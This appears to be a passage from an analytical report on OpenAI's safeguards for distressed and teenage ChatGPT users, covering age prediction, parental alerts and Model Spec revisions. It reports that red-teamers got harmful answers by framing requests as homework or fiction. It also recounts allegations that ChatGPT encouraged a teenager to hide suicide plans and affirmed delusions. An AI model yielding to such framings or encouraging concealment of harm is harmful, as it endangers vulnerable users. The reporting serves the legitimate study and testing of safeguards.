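As part of the plan, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT would handle distressed users. ChatGPT already had a router that chose, based on the conversation, between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI said the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, even if the user had chosen a different model.

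OpenAI's reason for routing conversations to its reasoning models was that they followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. It trains these models with deliberative alignment, in which they learn the text of safety rules and reason about how the rules apply before answering. Routing therefore addresses the weakness in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted in August. It would also make the wording of the rules matter more, because the model would reason from that wording.

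The weak point is detection. Someone who writes that he wants to die gives the router an obvious signal, but a manic user may show no distress at all.

In late September, adult users made the opposite complaint. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional messages to another model without telling them, and they objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. This only partly answered the objection about secrecy, since users had to notice the change before asking about it, and it did not address the objection to losing their choice of model. OpenAI's 3 October model update changed which model received these messages.

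### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other must accept it. The minimum age is 13. If the teenager later unlinks the accounts, ChatGPT notifies the parent.

Linking the accounts automatically reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn this setting off. Parents can't read the teenager's chats, but they can keep them out of model training, stop ChatGPT from saving memories, disable voice mode or image generation, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

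If OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If the staff see signs of acute distress, they contact the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI accepted that this would produce some false alarms but argued that it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

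The new alerts only partly met what the Raines had demanded in court, because parents received them only if accounts were linked and a reviewer judged the distress acute. The family wanted compulsory parental consent, but OpenAI made linking voluntary, so a teenager who hides suicidal thoughts from his parents may also decline their invitation to link accounts.

### Age prediction

Parental controls help only the families who set them up. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on 16 September, described a system that would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply teen safeguards automatically. The company wrote that when its principles conflicted, it would put "teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom". If it lacked information or confidence about someone's age, it would treat that person as a minor and offer adults a way to prove their age.

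Altman (2025) defended this ranking the same day in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that privacy in conversations with AI was extremely important because people tell chatbots increasingly personal things. But he also wrote that OpenAI might ask some users for identification, and he considered this loss of privacy for adults a worthwhile tradeoff.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. Users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 get the safeguards without any prediction. Adults whom the model misclassifies as under 18 can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity-verification company.

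One of the two kinds of mistake the system can make is to classify an adult as a minor. Suppose a 29-year-old nurse opens a new account, uses it mostly in the late afternoon, and asks for help with coursework and a novel. The model might classify her as under 18 because these habits resemble a schoolchild's. ChatGPT would then restrict violent roleplay and depictions of self-harm, which could get in the way of a scene in her novel. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, when a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, the account stays active and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify. The nurse can send a selfie to get the adult version back, but she stays in the teen version if she prefers to keep her face private.

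An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor faces a further risk if she is in crisis. In September, OpenAI wrote that it might involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress when it identified a user as under 18. Its privacy protections for adults would be of little use to her then.

A 15-year-old might give a false birth year and use an account that his older brother opened two years ago. The stated age and the age of the account both suggest an adult. If the age-prediction model classifies him as an adult with high confidence, OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases does not apply and he gets the adult version. He keeps the protections that apply to everyone, including conversation routing and the ban on encouraging self-harm, but ChatGPT does not add the teen restrictions. His parents receive no alert unless they have linked their account to his.

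Adults mistaken for teens will probably complain, but minors mistaken for adults have no reason to, so complaints alone would make the system look stricter than it is. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put some adults in teen mode, and that they objected to verifying their age as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI responded by pointing to its selfie check, which it called fast and simple. The check reduces the inconvenience, but adults still have to give up some privacy to use it.

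The only public error rate for OpenAI's age prediction system concerns teenagers. In March 2026, The Decoder cited a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure came from inside the company, and the system may have improved since.

OpenAI could identify more teenagers by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but adults outnumber minors on ChatGPT, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people. Suppose that of 800 million weekly users, 100 million are minors and 700 million are adults. If the system caught 88 percent of the minors and misjudged 5 percent of the adults, it would put 88 million minors and 35 million adults in the teen version, so more than a quarter of the people there would be adults. The 5 percent is hypothetical,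 and OpenAI has not published the real figure.

Some critics oppose checking ages at all. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argued that lawmakers were copying ineffective measures from social media regulation, including age verification. Ambrose preferred parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls do not protect teenagers whose parents do not use them, which is why OpenAI built age prediction.

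### Independent tests in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI relaunched its safeguards for minors as ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Child safety experts were wary and said OpenAI had to prove it could be trusted (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*).

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, gave the product its worst rating, "unacceptable risk". The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI had consulted on parental controls. Its researchers ran the same prompts on ChatGPT before and after the relaunch, more than 4,000 in all. They registered some accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT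 acknowledged it. This result is more worrying than an error based on someone's hours of activity, because a stated age is about the plainest signal a user can give.

Alerts were also unreliable. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The total was two alerts across 450 prompts, according to the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The same article noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology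 companies, which gives it no obvious motive to be harsh.

A second test avoided part of this objection. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* described how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. The researchers linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October they asked each account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parent accounts received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parent accounts had still received none five days after testing ended.

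The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41 percent. They then pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often by calling the request homework or fiction, and obtained 49 more harmful answers, bringing the total to 98, or 82 percent of the questions. The test used deliberately difficult questions and persistent prompting, so the results do not show how often teenagers in general receive harmful answers. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and that the group had not applied its method consistently across AI products. That could make comparisons between companies unfair, but it does not explain why two parents heard nothing.

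The group also said its research was helping Oregon, which sued OpenAI in November 2026 for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

### Altman's promise to loosen ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025, the day after Newsom signed SB 243, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious mental health issues. Within weeks it would offer a version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and in December, as age checks became more widespread, it would allow erotica for verified adults.

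Altman's statement is good evidence that concern about mental health had made ChatGPT more cautious, because he was explaining a disadvantage that OpenAI had chosen to impose on its customers. It also shows that the company was under commercial pressure to be less cautious. He gave no data to support his claim that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems. The next day, after a public backlash, he added that OpenAI was not loosening any mental health policies and would still put safety first for teenagers. This is hard to reconcile with his first post, unless the restrictions he meant to relax went further than the policies required.

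OpenAI kept the first part of the promise on 12 November, when it released GPT-5.1, which was warmer by default and gave users more choice over its tone. The erotica did not arrive in December. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described the January rollout as part of the preparations for adult content, and OpenAI wrote that age prediction would let it "treat adults like adults". Age prediction therefore had a commercial purpose as well as a protective one, so the lawsuits and inquiries are unlikely to be the whole reason for it.

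The same system then delayed adult mode. OpenAI confirmed a second delay on 6 March 2026, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026). The Wall Street Journal report on the 12 percent error rate also revealed that OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan in January. By the time of that report, The Decoder wrote, OpenAI had postponed adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming.

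## What OpenAI changed in October and December 2025, and how it matches the pressures

OpenAI revised the Model Spec three times between the Raine lawsuit and the end of 2025. The first revision, on 12 September, came 17 days after the parents sued, but it mostly dealt with matters unrelated to the suit. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new authority levels and new rules for agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. An agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to and avoid side effects it cannot undo. OpenAI also adopted "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can instead of refusing. The Raines' lawyers, however, wanted a return to flat refusal for self-harm.

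Two of the September changes still mattered for vulnerable users. OpenAI separated the root and system levels, which gave it a place for rules that it could vary with a user's age. It also added a section called "No other objectives", which it later described as a commitment to serve the user's benefit and not revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That section addresses the lawyers' charge that OpenAI put engagement first, although the release notes list it only as an improvement to the chain of command.

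### Delusions, mania and indirect signs of risk

In its 27 October revision, OpenAI (2025) extended the root-level section on self-harm, now headed "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". The model should affirm a user's feelings without affirming or escalating an "ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress, and it should try to recognise possible signs of delusions or mania.

In the first example, a user says, without showing distress, that television newscasters can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant says he seems to have noticed a strong link, explains that minds can find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to mention what he was thinking. In the forbidden reply, it tells him that his idea makes perfect sense. The approved reply may be too gentle, because a user looking for confirmation could remember the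 "strong link" and ignore the question.

In the second example, the same belief is causing the user stress, and he asks why the newscasters might be targeting him. The model should now decline to offer reasons, suggest that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts, and give crisis contacts. OpenAI marks the gentle questioning from the first example as a minor fault here because it does not address his distress. The forbidden reply contains made-up reasons involving hidden microphones and satellites.

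A third user has gone two nights without sleep, feels incredible and "closer to universal truths", and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. In the approved reply, the model points out the lack of sleep, says the decision may be impulsive, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or a loved one. It does not search for flights. This is a considerable intervention, because booking a flight is legal and OpenAI tells the model elsewhere in the document to respect users' autonomy. A healthy but overexcited traveller would find it patronising.

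All three examples consist of one message and one reply. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, the men in the best-known press reports, developed their beliefs with ChatGPT over days or weeks, and Brooks may not have sent any single message as alarming as the request for a flight. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the examples are meant to clarify a distinction, not to simulate a realistic conversation. That is a fair reason for keeping them short, but short examples don't show the model how to recognize when a long discussion of mathematics has become a delusion.

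OpenAI also widened the guidance on suicide. The model should now respond protectively when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user has not stated any intent. Examples include remarks that "everyone would be better off" without the speaker, and ambiguous statements that come with worrying details. In one example, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay his rent asks where to buy an everyday item. The model should respond to the possible danger and not answer the shopping question.

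### "Respect real-world ties"

The other major addition in October was a root-level section on relationships. It forbids the model to have any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". At root level, the rule binds even companies that build companion apps on OpenAI's models. OpenAI reserves this level mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine the chain of command, so it was treating emotional dependence as serious.

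The section allows companionship. When a user confesses romantic feelings for the chatbot, it says in the approved reply that closeness is natural and that the feelings are fine if they do not harm real relationships or make the user withdraw from life. In the forbidden reply, the chatbot returns the feelings and adds, "I see you like they never could."

Another user feels like giving up on people and wonders whether to stop talking to all his friends because they never understand him. The model should sympathise, warn that cutting everyone off may leave him lonelier, and ask whether he has told them how he feels. It must not reply that people let you down and that he should focus on what he has "here with me". In a third example, a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, and the approved reply leaves the decision to her. OpenAI had promised this behaviour on 4 August, before the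 lawsuit.

The difficulty is that the model has only the information the user gives it. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it, and a pleasant conversation about films would then break no rule, even if it were the fifth conversation that day.

### What the October version kept

OpenAI kept the instruction that the Raines' lawyers attacked most strongly, never to "change or quit the conversation". It left the instruction at user level, so a developer can override it, for instance to hand a distressed customer to a human.

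The October version also keeps the presumption of good intent. Its section on illicit behaviour forbids the model from asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The lawyers had argued that a model under this rule could not tell which requests were about suicide. The new guidance on indirect signs partly meets that objection because it lets the model act on worrying context without asking what the user meant.

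OpenAI announced no change to the instruction to stay in the conversation in its notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, or in its note of 29 October 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This is only weak evidence that the wording survived, because the last revision reorganised the whole document around five values, including harm minimisation, as OpenAI describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

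The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, but he disliked one change that relates to the rules for vulnerable users. OpenAI's explanation of what root-level rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

### The model update of 3 October and its results

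OpenAI updated ChatGPT before it revised the Model Spec. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of its default model, to better recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to crisis resources. According to OpenAI, the updated model handled these conversations as well as the slower reasoning model, so ChatGPT's router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, the same day as the revised Model Spec. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of trouble in a given week and how much ChatGPT's answers had improved. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's total that month.

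| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Approximate number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Automated score, August model to October model | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in non-compliant answers in actual use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

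The first row counts people with "possible signs" of psychosis or mania, people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and people who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group. None of the figures shows that ChatGPT caused these problems, because many people would have had them anyway.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 160,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detected 80 percent of them, or 128,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.054 percent of everyone else, that would add about 432,000 people and bring the total to 560,000. Fewer than one in four of the flagged users would then be real cases. These error rates are invented. The true number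 could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate if the system misses many people. The estimates do show that OpenAI believed the problem could involve hundreds of thousands of users a week, far more than the dozens of cases in the press.

The automated scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that AI models did the grading and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. Choosing such cases makes the older model look worse than it was in ordinary use, and probably exaggerates the improvement, since a new model will get some of its predecessor's failures right by chance. On two separate self-harm tests in the addendum, scores rose less, from 87.4 to 93.3 percent where users expressed intent and from 80.5 to 89 percent where they asked for instructions.

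Clinicians found less improvement than the automated graders did. In mental health conversations, the automated failure rate fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of about 89 percent, while psychiatrists and psychologists found 39 percent fewer undesired answers. These results do not conflict, because the two comparisons used different older models. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already admitted was missing signs of delusion, so a large improvement should have been easy to achieve.

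The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50 percent of the time. The clinicians still disagreed about roughly one answer in four, which limits how precisely anyone can measure an improvement. They were also not fully independent, because OpenAI recruited them from its own network of physicians, whose members helped to write ideal answers and advised on the company's approach.

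OpenAI defined the behaviour it wanted, trained the model towards it and then measured how often the model complied. The results are good evidence that the October model followed OpenAI's policy more closely than the August model did, but they cannot show that the policy is right or that users were better off. That would require tracking what happened to people after their conversations.

OpenAI's sample answers raise that question. In one, a frightened user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him that nothing can steal his thoughts, offers breathing exercises and suggests a doctor or a friend, but it ends with "Let's keep talking" and asks what frightens him most. A clinician worried about the user feeling rejected might approve of this ending, but one who thinks long conversations are part of the danger would not. OpenAI did report that its latest models stayed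 more than 95 percent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, which addresses the weakness it had admitted in August.

### The Under-18 Principles and the August 2026 revision

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec covering users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and support, to avoid treating teenagers as adults or condescending to them, and to be transparent. The new section adds to the existing rules, which still apply.

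The model should refuse to engage teenagers in immersive roleplay that involves self-harm, sex or violence. It should also refuse to help them with dangerous activities, substance misuse or concealing harm. When there is a credible risk, it should step in early, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve parents or other trusted adults. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. The Raines had demanded that the model end the conversation when a user raises suicide methods, but the announcement does not say that it should.

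OpenAI showed an early draft to the American Psychological Association. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, said that young people's use of AI "should be thoroughly supervised" and discussed with trusted adults. In his published statement, he supported stronger precautions for young users in general but did not assess OpenAI's wording. He also called for more supervision than the Model Spec can provide, since it governs what the model writes and cannot ensure that parents supervise its use.

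On 18 August 2026 OpenAI tightened the rules on relationships with teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The earlier rules focused on romantic and sexualised roleplay, but a chatbot can encourage attachment without roleplay, for example by telling a lonely 14-year-old that it missed her. The same revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could also help with delusions, although OpenAI did not present it that way.

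The independent tests that autumn suggest that the stricter text had not yet produced reliably stricter behaviour.

### Comparing the changes with the pressures

The guidance on delusions fits the press reports better than it fits the lawsuit or the FTC inquiry. Delusions are not central to the Raine case, and many of the FTC's questions were about minors. The sleepless traveller in the October changes is also very similar to the sleepless driver in OpenAI's own post of 26 August, and the company was probably working on that problem before the Raines sued.

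The section on real-world ties is harder to trace. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine that it knew him more fully than his brother did. The forbidden reply, "I see you like they never could", similarly contrasts a chatbot that understands with people who do not. Someone at OpenAI may well have had the Raine complaint in mind. But the example concerns a user in love with the chatbot, and Altman had received emails in March from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, so OpenAI could have written the line without reading the complaint.

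The changes match the pressures most closely where they concern teenagers. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT discouraged their son from letting his family notice his plans, and in the Under-18 Principles OpenAI tells the model to refuse to help conceal harm and to bring in parents. The FTC, the Senate subcommittee and California's legislature had all focused on minors that autumn. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, also presented the December changes as a response to pressure, but opened with teenagers' growing use of chatbots rather than any particular lawsuit or regulator.

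OpenAI kept the instruction never to quit the conversation, which suggests that it was not rewriting the document mainly to answer the complaint. This was the obvious sentence to remove for that purpose, although the family's lawyers made their full case against it only five days before the revision. OpenAI may have kept the instruction because it believed that abandoning a suicidal user is dangerous, a view its examples had suggested since 2024.

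OpenAI published the October revision one day after its answers to the FTC may have been due, and one day before the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company restructure. The timing was convenient and suggests that these pressures played a part, but it proves little. The updated model had been in use since 3 October, and OpenAI also needed time to evaluate it, which could explain the date.

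### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI did not attribute the October wording to any of these pressures. It said the revision made "some of our longstanding goals more explicit". Jason Wolfe, who announced the revision for the company, called it "new guidance", according to the blog post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can write down an old goal for the first time.

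The order of events partly supports OpenAI's account. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI said that it usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and that much of the writing puts existing work into simpler language. The October text came 24 days after the model update, so it recorded a policy OpenAI had already adopted. Any outside influence on that policy must have come earlier.

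"Longstanding" is more doubtful. OpenAI had written about its concerns over sycophancy and emotional over-reliance since the spring, but it acknowledged that it did not yet have its tests for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania when it launched the August model. It added both areas to its standard safety tests only in October. If these were longstanding goals, OpenAI had not been checking systematically whether its models met them.

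In its March 2026 post, OpenAI gives four usual reasons for revising the Model Spec: public issues and feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in policy, and new capabilities or products. It mentions the rules for under-18 users as an example of keeping up with new products. OpenAI does not list lawsuits or regulators as a separate reason, but a failure that becomes public through a lawsuit could easily count as a public issue. Legal, policy and communications staff also comment on drafts.

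OpenAI had also acknowledged legal risk as a concern before any of these events. In the version of 11 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its three goals, and it kept those words in October.
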